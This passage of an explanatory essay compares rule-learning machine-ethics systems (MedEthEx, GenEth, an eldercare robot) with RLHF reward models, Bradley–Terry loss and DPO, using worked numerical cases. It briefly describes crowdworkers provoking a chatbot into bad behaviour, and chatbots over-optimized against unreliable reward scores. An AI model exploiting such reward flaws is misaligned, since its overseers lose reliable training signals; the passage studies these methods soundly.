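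In another case, the next dose would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the robot should not notify anyone. The ethicist names benefit as the relevant feature. This time the better action lacks that feature, so the program proposes a duty to minimize benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program changes the duty to maximizing benefit. But the better action now does worse on the only duty involved, so nothing explains why it is better. Prompted for another feature, the ethicist answers that not notifying anyone respects the patient's autonomy, and then scores autonomy in the first case too.

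A third dose would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and here the robot should notify the overseer. On a scale from −1 to +1, this case has the same scores as the comfort dose but the opposite verdict. The program detects the contradiction and lets the ethicist change one of the verdicts, name a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a finer scale. The ethicist chooses a finer scale and gives the large benefit 2 points. GenEth then derives a principle that gives the same answers in this dilemma as the one learned from the four medical patients.

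The final case was new to the Andersons' work. The dose again offers only a small benefit, but the patient does not respond to the reminder at all. The overseer needs to know this, so the robot should notify them. The scores again match those of the comfort dose, but a finer scale would not separate the two cases because the benefit is the same in both. The ethicist adds a new feature, interaction, and the program adds a clause that favors notifying when the patient is not interacting.

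This dialog is closer to Rawls's procedure than MedEthEx was, because the ethicist can withdraw a verdict that conflicts with another. It also shares a weakness with Rawls's procedure, because an ethicist who wants to keep both verdicts can nearly always find some difference between the two situations and call it a feature. The finished principle will then be consistent, but its consistency is no evidence that the verdicts were right. Ross might add that he would expect the list of features to grow whenever someone thinks of an awkward case if the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature.

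### Six driving cases

The later version of *GENETH* applies the program to cars. An automated system must either take control from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, or leave the driver in control. The ethicist's answers produce five duties, all to be maximized: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The table gives the duty differentials for the better action in each of the six training cases.

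| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve: the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaving: the driver goes in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital: the driver speeds to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
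| Hay bale: the driver brakes for a bale, and the vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Racing: the driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian: someone is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth learns from these cases much as MedEthEx did, by raising lower bounds until they exclude the swapped, negative examples.

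The swerve case introduces only the first three duties. Its differentials are (0, 0, 2), and those of its negative example are (0, 0, −2). They differ only in autonomy, so the program raises the autonomy bound from −2 to −1 and leaves the other bounds unchanged. After this one case, the principle is Δ autonomy ≥ −1, which means that in this dilemma the system should never take control.

The weaving case breaks this rule. Its differentials are (0, 2, −2), so the autonomy bound of −1 excludes it, while its negative example, (0, −2, 2), meets that bound. The program has to exclude the negative example without losing either of the positive ones, and no single set of bounds can do this. It therefore adds a second clause. The principle now makes an action preferable if either of these conditions holds:

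- Δ lane ≥ −1 and Δ autonomy ≥ −1
- Δ lane ≥ 1

The swerve case satisfies the first condition and the weaving case satisfies the second.

The hospital case introduces the duties about speed and harm but doesn't change the principle. Leaving control with the driver is better for autonomy and makes no difference to lane-keeping, so it already satisfies the first condition.

In the hay bale case, the ethicist decides that collision and harm need a wider scale, from −2 to +2. The better action sacrifices autonomy and has no effect on the lane, so neither existing clause covers it, and the program adds a third, Δ collision ≥ 1. The swapped hay bale example, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), still satisfies the clause on lane and autonomy, so the program adds Δ harm ≥ −3 to that clause to exclude it.

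After all six cases, the principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- Δ lane ≥ 1
- Δ collision ≥ 1
- Δ harm ≥ 1
- Δ speed ≥ 1 and Δ harm ≥ −1
- Δ lane, Δ autonomy, Δ speed and Δ harm are all ≥ −1

Only the last clause sets a bound on autonomy. It favors leaving the driver in control when staying in the lane, speed and harm to people give no reason to intervene, so the driver's autonomy is little more than a tie-breaker. If a driver exceeds the limit only mildly, by one point instead of two, taking control has differentials of (0, 0, −2, 2, 0). These satisfy the speed clause, so the system should take over the car. The six cases do not settle whether this is right, because only the racing driver and the hospital trip taught the program anything about speeding, and neither is much like someone driving slightly too fast on an empty road.

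A more serious gap appears when a driver crosses the line to avoid a child and the automated system would steer the car back into its lane. If each duty at stake scores one point either way, taking control has differentials of (0, 2, −2, 0, −2), which satisfy the lane clause, and leaving control with the driver has (0, −2, 2, 0, 2), which satisfy the harm clause. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. The speed clause avoids this problem because it includes a condition, learned from the hospital case, that harm must not get worse. The lane clause has no such condition because no training case included a good reason for leaving the lane that taking control would defeat.

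*GENETH* acknowledges that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system might face, and says that further cases should refine the principle. Adding the child as a seventh case would fix the lane clause. GenEth can also suggest the kinds of cases that would help, such as those involving combinations of duties that the principle does not yet cover, but an ethicist must still come up with the specific case, such as the one involving the child.

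### The Ethical Turing Test

To find out whether other ethicists would agree with GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, which measures how often a machine and an ethicist choose the same action. Like Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which doesn't require a definition of intelligence, it doesn't require a definition of "ethical". The Andersons chose ethicists over ordinary people as the standard because people often behave badly.

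Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment (the refusal dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. The project's own ethicist matched the program on all 28 questions, while the other four differed from it on three, three, four and seven. Excluding the project's ethicist, the answers matched in 95 of 112 cases, or 85%. Guessing between two actions would produce a match about 50% of the time.

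About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. On these, the program necessarily gave the verdict it had learned, so a match shows only that another ethicist shares that verdict. This is still useful to know because the method depends on such agreement. Only the other 40%, about 11 questions, tested how well the principles extend to new cases. In the driving domain, six of the eight questions were the training cases. The two new ones involved a driver who mildly exceeds the speed limit and a driver who brakes for a hay bale with nobody close behind.

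*GENETH* points out that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and takes this as evidence of a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 questions. The 17 mismatches fell on the other 11 questions, with at most two on each because a majority always agreed, so five questions had one dissenter and six had two. The project's own ethicist never dissented. On the six questions with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists therefore split evenly, and the project's ethicist cast the deciding vote.

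Treatment reconsideration was the most contested domain, even though the Andersons had started with medicine partly because its ethicists agree so often. They respond that an autonomous machine is unlikely to work in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains where one might. Medication reminding was one of those three, yet it involves much the same duties as treatment reconsideration. One possible reason for the difference in agreement is that the doctor's dilemma depends on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and people reading a short description can easily judge this differently.

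The Andersons thought that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the result. If ethicists disagreed because they pictured different situations, clearer wording would be a fair correction. But a question that highlights the features the program uses also makes the ethicist less likely to notice any the program has left out. The test compares only answers, though the Andersons had earlier wanted to compare the ethicists' justifications with the machine's as well.

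### A robot with seven duties

Deciding whether to notify someone is a small part of what a care robot would do. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe how to use a learned principle to select all of the robot's actions. The robot scores each possible action on every duty, compares the actions two at a time, sorts them and carries out the best one. They argue that designers have mostly dealt with ethics by blocking particular bad behaviors, which often restricts machines more than necessary. A principle that ranks all the robot's actions can also lead it to help someone. Even recharging is an ethical choice on this view, because a robot with a flat battery cannot help anyone.

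Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine such a robot in an assisted living facility. It makes its rounds, offering to fetch drinks and carry messages, until it is time to remind a resident to take a medication that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. The timing matters little, so the robot accepts the delay and returns to its rounds. Later, he is close to the point at which, according to a doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain. The robot reminds him again, he ignores it, and it fetches a nurse. As in the timeline for EthEl, the robot's response changed because the harm at stake had increased, but this robot also had to weigh reminding him against everything else it could do.

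The Andersons built a version of this robot with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a slide presentation from 2017, list ten things the robot can perceive, including a low battery, a refused medication, a patient who has not moved for a long time and a warning that the patient has ignored. From these, the robot fills in a table of scores for six actions on seven duties. In the example on the slides, every action scores 0 on three of the duties: minimizing harm, minimizing non-interaction and preventing immobility. The scores on the other four are:

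| Action | Honor commitments | Maintain readiness | Maximize good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. The scores fit a moment when a reminder is due, since reminding is the only action that honors a commitment. Reminding is better for commitments than engaging the patient and no worse for anything else, so choosing between those two requires no weighing. Other comparisons involve a trade-off. Reminding is 2 points better for commitments than either charging or looking for a task, but it is 2 points worse for readiness than charging and 2 points worse for doing good than looking for a task. Adding up each row would leave all three tied at −1, but the learned principle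 breaks the tie in favor of the commitment.

To sort more than two actions, the robot needs comparisons that form a consistent order. Otherwise, the action ranked first may depend on which pairs it compares first. *GENETH* describes the relation that a principle defines as transitive, meaning that if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, the first is also preferable to the third. But the example of the driver who swerves to avoid a child shows that learning from a few cases does not guarantee a consistent ranking of even two actions. With six actions, there are 15 pairs to compare at every decision, and the scores change during the day.

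Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, present the approach in a simulated and a real robot. This takes the method well beyond a medical advisor with 18 possible cases, but the system still learns only the principle that compares the scores. MedEthEx got its scores by questioning a doctor who had met the patient. The later robot has to derive them from what it perceives, and its list has a single item for "refused medication", whether the patient refused out of faith, confusion or panic.

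## How does RLHF turn many people's comparisons into a reward?

The Andersons' principles could rank two actions only after a person or sensor had described the situation in terms of duties. RLHF skips this step. Its labelers compare replies directly, and the reward model learns from their choices to give each reply a score, or reward.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early example. It began as GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into a model that does what users ask.

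### Collecting the comparisons

A model that only predicts text may continue a doctor's question with more questions, because many web pages continue that way. Ouyang and colleagues therefore first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts (the texts that users type in). This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the model that the later stages start from.

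The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and labelers rank them. Ranking is faster than judging pairs one at a time, since ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

Developers could instead ask for a score, as the Andersons did for each duty. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. MedEthEx could use scores because it dealt with one dilemma, in which every number had a fixed meaning, but a labeler who moves from a recipe to a poem to medical advice has no such scale.

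### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. To train this network, they need an assumption about how scores relate to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

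P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one will beat the other.

In the case of the doctor whose patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, reply A advises her to respect his decision, and reply B suggests another conversation. Suppose an untrained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%.

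The loss measures how badly the model predicted the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to the other)

If the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being picked, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, when the labeler picks A and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, when she picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. For each comparison, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to either score equals the probability the model gave to the option the labeler didn't pick. Surprising choices therefore change the model most. Here, the gradient is 0.27 in size if she picks A, which widens the gap between the scores, and 0.73 if she picks B, which narrows it.

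Suppose 100 labelers compare these two replies, and 73 of them pick A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is picked is also 73%, which means a difference in reward of about 1. If the labelers split evenly, the best difference is 0. Unlike MedEthEx, a reward model can therefore learn from contradictory judgments.

The reward difference of 1 doesn't show why people disagreed. Perhaps 73 labelers firmly believe that the patient should decide and 27 firmly believe that the doctor should persist. Or perhaps all 100 thought the replies were about equally good, and most preferred A's tone. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern point out in *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) that most RLHF methods treat the choices of many people as if one person had made them. Public datasets typically don't record which labeler made which choice, so nobody can tell afterwards which explanation is right.

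Their own method has several people label each pair, estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of agreement, and gives more weight to the more reliable people. They tested it on simulated robots with simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people. In most cases, the robots performed better than those trained on a majority vote. The method can also detect a minority whose choices consistently differ from the majority's. But it assumes that most of the crowd shares one idea of good behavior and that this idea is correct, which is harder to defend for moral questions than for teaching a robot to walk.

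### What the scores mean

Adding 5 to every score would change none of the predictions, because only differences matter. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, so that answers written by labelers average 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even adding a different amount for each prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. A score of 2 therefore does not mean that a reply is ethically acceptable. We also cannot tell from the comparisons whether a reply that scores 2 on one question is better than a reply that scores 1 on another.

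Giving each reply a single score guarantees a consistent order. GenEth's driving principle could rank each of two actions above the other, but a reward model cannot do this with two replies to the same prompt. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads a third reply, C, by 1 point, then A leads C by 2 points, and the formula predicts that 88% of labelers will prefer A to C. This consistency comes from assuming that each reply has a single score, and the labelers' actual choices may not be consistent.

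Developers can test how well the formula fits by using comparisons held back from training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they trained a reward model only on choices about helpfulness, its predicted probabilities closely matched how often people chose each reply, but adding choices about harmlessness made the predictions slightly too close to 50%. Christiano and colleagues had adjusted the formula to account for carelessness by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward.

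### Training the chatbot on the score

In the next stage, the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers, with no labeler involved. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and 256,000 rounds of answering and scoring. The reward model saves human labeling because people make each choice once, and the model trained on those choices can score any number of answers.

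The developers also subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts from the fine-tuned model it started as:

total reward = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the chatbot's current probability of giving that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made each of the 100 words in reply A 1.5 times as likely as before. The logarithm is then 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5. With β at 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.81, which is most of the one-point gap between replies A and B.

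*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from always producing the same kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The reward model's scores become unreliable on less familiar answers, and if the model is trained on those scores for too long, people start to like its answers less.

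The penalty also determines what happens to a minority view. In theory, the best possible chatbot for this total reward gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model gives replies A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point more because 73% of labelers chose it. If β is 1, the ideal chatbot gives A 73% of the time, matching the labelers. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of A are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The chatbot would almost never give B, which suggests another conversation, although more than a quarter of the labelers preferred that advice. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a weak penalty (a small β) still pushes the chatbot toward always giving the majority's answer.

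### Direct preference optimization

The same formula makes it possible to drop the separate reward model, as Rafailov and colleagues showed with direct preference optimization (DPO). They solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It takes a lot of computation to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reply's score from the other's. The remaining terms measure how much training has changed each reply's probability, and developers can put them directly into the loss and train the chatbot on the comparisons. Suppose the labeler chose reply A, and training has so far doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With β at 0.1, the implied difference in scores is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the predicted chance of choosing A is only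 53%, so training continues to raise A's probability relative to B's. In experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarizing and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. DPO still needs the same comparisons and makes the same assumption about them. The score is now implicit in the chatbot's probabilities and is no easier to interpret.

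### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF started with simulated robots and Atari video games, not ethics or language. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train programs to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define in a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The robots learned nearly as well from these choices as from the tasks' true scores. Results in the video games were mixed, and the program trained on human choices never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

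They also found that the timing of the comparisons matters. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, in a test with simulated labels, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Developers have since tended to repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's outputs. Bai and colleagues did so about once a week.

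Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on people's choices, and labelers preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, so its scores depended on more than fluency. But it was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

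Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF from one task to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed in, including requests for advertisements and questions about history. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance at predicting the other, because the most obliging answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. A reward model trained on both could learn to favor helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Labelers preferred the final chatbot's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers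 warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks.

| Study | Human comparisons | What labelers had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | The clip in which "better things happen", with notes on each task |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | The better summary of a post |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,207 prompts | The order from best to worst, with helpfulness as the most important criterion |
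| Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | The more helpful and honest reply or, in the harmlessness task, the more harmful one |

The InstructGPT rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. Labeling time grew too. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for a video game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The summaries took labelers thousands of hours.

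### How moral judgment entered

None of these studies asked labelers which of two actions was ethically better. In the video games, "better things" meant shooting enemy ships and not getting shot. For the summaries, labelers judged how faithfully each one conveyed the post to someone who had not read it.

The InstructGPT labelers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while producing the training data. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, citing medical advice as a high-stakes area. A labeler comparing two replies to the doctor could therefore have followed her instructions correctly and preferred one reply in training and the other in the evaluation.

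Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that lying isn't helpful. In the harmlessness task, the workers tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and then picked the worse of its two replies. The other reply counted as the better one in training. These conversations can teach a chatbot to refuse plainly harmful requests, but they are less useful for a dilemma like the antibiotic patient's, where there is a moral reason for each option.

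Labelers classified 1.1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as asking for moral judgments, though they did not check every prompt. If that share is typical, the training data included about 365 such prompts and at least 2,000 pairs of answers to them, far more than the four judgments MedEthEx learned from.

The larger difference is that the Andersons' ethicists judged a dilemma by itself, whereas the InstructGPT labelers ranked answers by overall quality, so an answer with worse moral advice could win because it was clearer or more complete. The labelers could also tick boxes to show that an answer gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly each worker preferred the chosen reply, discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. A fairly mild preference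 for one reply's wording therefore counted as much as a strong objection to the other reply's advice.

Treating morality as one part of quality also helps with the many requests that raise moral issues without asking a moral question. An ethicist looking for cases would probably pass over a request for a funny speech for a colleague's retirement party, because it doesn't describe a dilemma. A labeler comparing two drafts can still mark down the one that humiliates the colleague.

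### Feedback from other models

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on which reply was preferred, so the labeler need not be a person. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to the work of Bai and colleagues, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used an AI model's feedback for harmlessness. Rafailov and colleagues describe this approach as one in which people supply a written rubric (a list of criteria) and a language model applies it to produce the comparisons. People then contribute a short text instead of thousands of separate choices, which brings RLHF closer to the Andersons' written principles, although the result is still a score computed by a neural network.

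Developers can also reuse comparisons that others have collected. Stiennon and colleagues published all their summary comparisons, and Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness data. Rafailov and colleagues expect developers who use DPO to prefer such public datasets to gathering their own. The choices of a few dozen contractors, made under one company's instructions, can therefore shape chatbots whose developers never met or instructed those contractors.

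## What happens when both methods are given the same cases?

A reward model normally reads text, but to compare a learned reward with a learned principle directly, we can give it MedEthEx's duty scores instead. The simplest reward multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = w_n × n + w_b × b + w_a × a

Here n, b and a are an action's scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The weights express how much each duty matters, and the action with the higher reward is preferable.

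### Why no weights fit the four patients

Anderson and colleagues rejected such weights when they chose ILP, and *GENETH* refers to a formal proof that weights are not enough. The following proof is reconstructed from the published scores.

For each of the four patients, the right action must have the higher reward, so the weighted sum of its duty differentials must be positive. Adding positive sums together gives another positive sum. Two such additions are enough to show that the weights don't exist:

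- the antibiotic patient plus twice the cancer patient: (−4, −4, 3) + 2 × (2, 2, −2) = (0, 0, −1)
- twice the virus patient plus the patient with the facial growth: 2 × (0, −2, 2) + (0, 4, −2) = (0, 0, 2)

Harm and benefit cancel out in both lines, leaving only autonomy. The first result is positive only if autonomy has a negative weight, and the second only if autonomy has a positive weight. The weight can't be both, so at least one of the four verdicts is wrong whatever the weights are.

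The autonomy scores cause the trouble. Accepting a refusal is 3 points better for autonomy than trying again if the refusal is fully autonomous, and 2 points better otherwise. Full autonomy can therefore count for only 1.5 times as much as partial autonomy. Both verdicts require it to count for more than twice as much, because the antibiotic patient's full autonomy has to outweigh severe harm and a great benefit together, while the cancer patient's partial autonomy must not outweigh half as much of each.

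### A reward that fits all 18 cases

The published definitions attach a number to each of three situations: the doctor tries again (−1), accepts a refusal she doubts (+1) or accepts a fully autonomous one (+2). Nothing in them requires the number to measure how much autonomy matters. We can therefore keep the situations and change the numbers. The following reward, also constructed from the published table, does this:

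reward = 2n + b + g(a), where g(−1) = 0, g(1) = 3 and g(2) = 13

The two actions have opposite scores for harm and benefit, so each level of harm moves the comparison 4 points toward trying again, and each level of benefit moves it 2. Severe harm and a great benefit together total 12 points, just under the 13 for full autonomy. The 3 points for partial autonomy outweigh some benefit (2 points) but not a great benefit or any harm (at least 4 points each).

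The table shows how far accepting the refusal leads trying again in every case. A negative number means that the doctor should try again.

| Preventable harm | Possible benefit | Fully autonomous refusal | Refusal not fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13 | 3 |
| None | Some | 11 | 1 (virus) |
| None | Great | 9 | −1 (facial growth) |
| Some | None | 9 | −1 |
| Some | Some | 7 | −3 (cancer) |
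| Some | Great | 5 | −5 |
| Severe | None | 5 | −5 |
| Severe | Some | 3 | −7 |
| Severe | Great | 1 (antibiotic) | −9 |

All 18 answers match those of MedEthEx. The proof therefore rules out a weighted sum of the published scores, but not a numerical reward. A neural network is not restricted to weighted sums, so the Andersons' objection does not apply to the reward models that chatbot developers use.

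This reward doesn't show that a reward model would have learned the right answers from four cases, because its numbers were chosen with all 18 answers already known. Reducing the weight on harm from 2 to 1 turns it into the points rule discussed earlier, which also fits the four training cases but gives a different answer in one of the other 14. A reward model needs some inductive bias to select one of these rewards over the other, just as MedEthEx needs an inductive bias.

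The Bradley–Terry formula converts these margins into the share of labelers expected to choose the right action. The antibiotic patient, the virus patient and the patient with the facial growth each have a margin of 1, which gives an expected share of 73%. The cancer patient's margin of 3 gives 95%. The man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds without risking severe complications has a margin of 7, which gives 99.9%.

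These percentages depend on the scale of the reward, so they don't estimate how many ethicists would agree. Doubling every number in the reward would leave the 18 answers unchanged but raise 73% to 88%. If every labeler gave the published verdicts, training would keep increasing the scale, because larger margins always reduce the loss. The margins become informative only when labelers sometimes disagree. MedEthEx has nothing comparable, because a clause either holds or does not. *GENETH* raises the possibility of giving each clause a probability, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind the cases it came from.

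### Comparisons outside the 18 cases

The clauses and the reward behave differently from each other outside the refusal dilemma. Suppose a patient is equally willing to take any of three pills. A strong drug would probably prevent severe harm (+2 for nonmaleficence), a mild drug would prevent some harm (+1), and a placebo would prevent none (0). The pills do not differ in benefit or autonomy.

The mild drug is better than the placebo, with differentials of (1, 0, 0). These satisfy MedEthEx's second clause, so the mild drug supersedes the placebo. Reversing the comparison gives differentials of (−1, 0, 0), which satisfy the same clause because its bound for nonmaleficence is −1. The placebo therefore also supersedes the mild drug, even though it is worse on one duty and no better on the others.

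The principle had already ranked each of two treatments above the other in a hard case, where one prevented severe harm and the other brought a great benefit. This case involves no trade-off, but the principle still gives contradictory answers.

This cannot happen in the refusal dilemma, where the harm differential is always 0, 2 or 4 in size. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the space the second clause covers is "somewhat speculative", because it extends below the virus patient's own values.

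Two actions that supersede each other can't consistently be treated as tied. In *GENETH*, a principle sorts actions into groups of equally preferable actions. The mild drug and the placebo supersede each other, and so do the strong drug and the mild drug, so if these were ties, all three pills would be tied. But the strong drug supersedes the placebo without being superseded by it, because the placebo's differentials against the strong drug, (−2, 0, 0), satisfy no clause. GenEth's driving principle has the same fault, because its last clause tolerates an action that is one point worse for harm but not one that is two points worse.

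An ethicist could fix this by adding the mild drug and the placebo as a fifth case, but the case is so obvious that an ethicist looking for dilemmas might not think of it.

The reward 2n + b + g(a) does not need such a case. It scores the strong drug 2 points above the mild drug and the mild drug 2 points above the placebo.

The drawback of this consistency is that a reward has to place every pair of actions on one scale, including pairs that no labeler has judged. For example, the reward scores the treatment that prevents severe harm 4 points higher than the one that brings a great benefit, which corresponds to 98% confidence in the first. If a great benefit counts for 5 points instead of 2 (and its loss for −5), and g(2) is raised from 13 to 19, the new reward still gives the right answer in all 18 cases, but it prefers the second treatment by 2 points. The ethicists' verdicts support neither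 preference. A doctor who received MedEthEx's contradictory answer would at least know that the question is unsettled, whereas either reward would give her a clear ranking and no warning.

### When the judges disagree

If two ethicists gave opposite verdicts on the patient with the facial growth, the same differentials would be both a positive and a negative example, and no set of clauses could cover one without the other. GenEth then stops and prompts the ethicist to resolve the contradiction. *GENETH* presents this as a way to find out whether people disagree because they see different features in the case, see them to different degrees or weigh them differently. If the contradiction can't be resolved, the Andersons would not let a machine decide.

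When annotators disagree, a standard reward model fits the margin between its scores to the split in their votes. Developers could instead keep the opposing views separate. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers handle disagreement in very different ways and often don't give their reasons in their technical reports.

Averaging is sensible if labelers share one view and differ only through carelessness. Weighting labelers by their reliability, as Chhan and colleagues did, helps only with carelessness. Even there, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, points out that a single reliability score per labeler cannot represent somebody who judges code well and medical dilemmas badly.

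### Averaging as an election

When labelers persistently disagree, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method ranks the options by Borda count, a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for cases with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity. An option's Borda count is, up to a change of scale, the average share of labelers who prefer it to each of the other options.

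The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, each option's total predicted wins across all opponents equal its total actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins must get the highest score. The theorem assumes a fixed list of options, unlimited data, pairs drawn equally often and a model that can give each option any score.

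With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the theorem adds nothing to the 18 cases. But a chatbot can write more than two replies. Suppose reply A advises the doctor to respect her patient's religious refusal, reply B suggests another conversation, and reply C suggests asking his relatives to pressure him. Suppose also that 60 of 100 labelers think the patient should decide and rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 40 want the doctor to persist and rank them B, C, A.

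| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: respect the decision | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: another conversation | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: involve the relatives | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but B gets the highest score because it has the highest average. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 points ahead of A, so the model predicts that 42% of labelers prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the starting model gives both replies equally often and the penalty is weak (β = 0.1), the ideal chatbot gives B about 21 times as often as A.

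Reply C changes the outcome although nobody ranks it first. Without it, A would win by 60 to 40. The advice a chatbot learns to give can therefore depend on which inferior replies were included in the comparison. MedEthEx's clauses compare two actions using only those actions' scores, so adding a third cannot reverse their ranking.

The majority could also get its way by lying. If the 60 labelers claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this incentive to lie a weakness of RLHF. Contractors paid by the task may have little reason to lie, but people who care about how a chatbot answers a moral question would have one.

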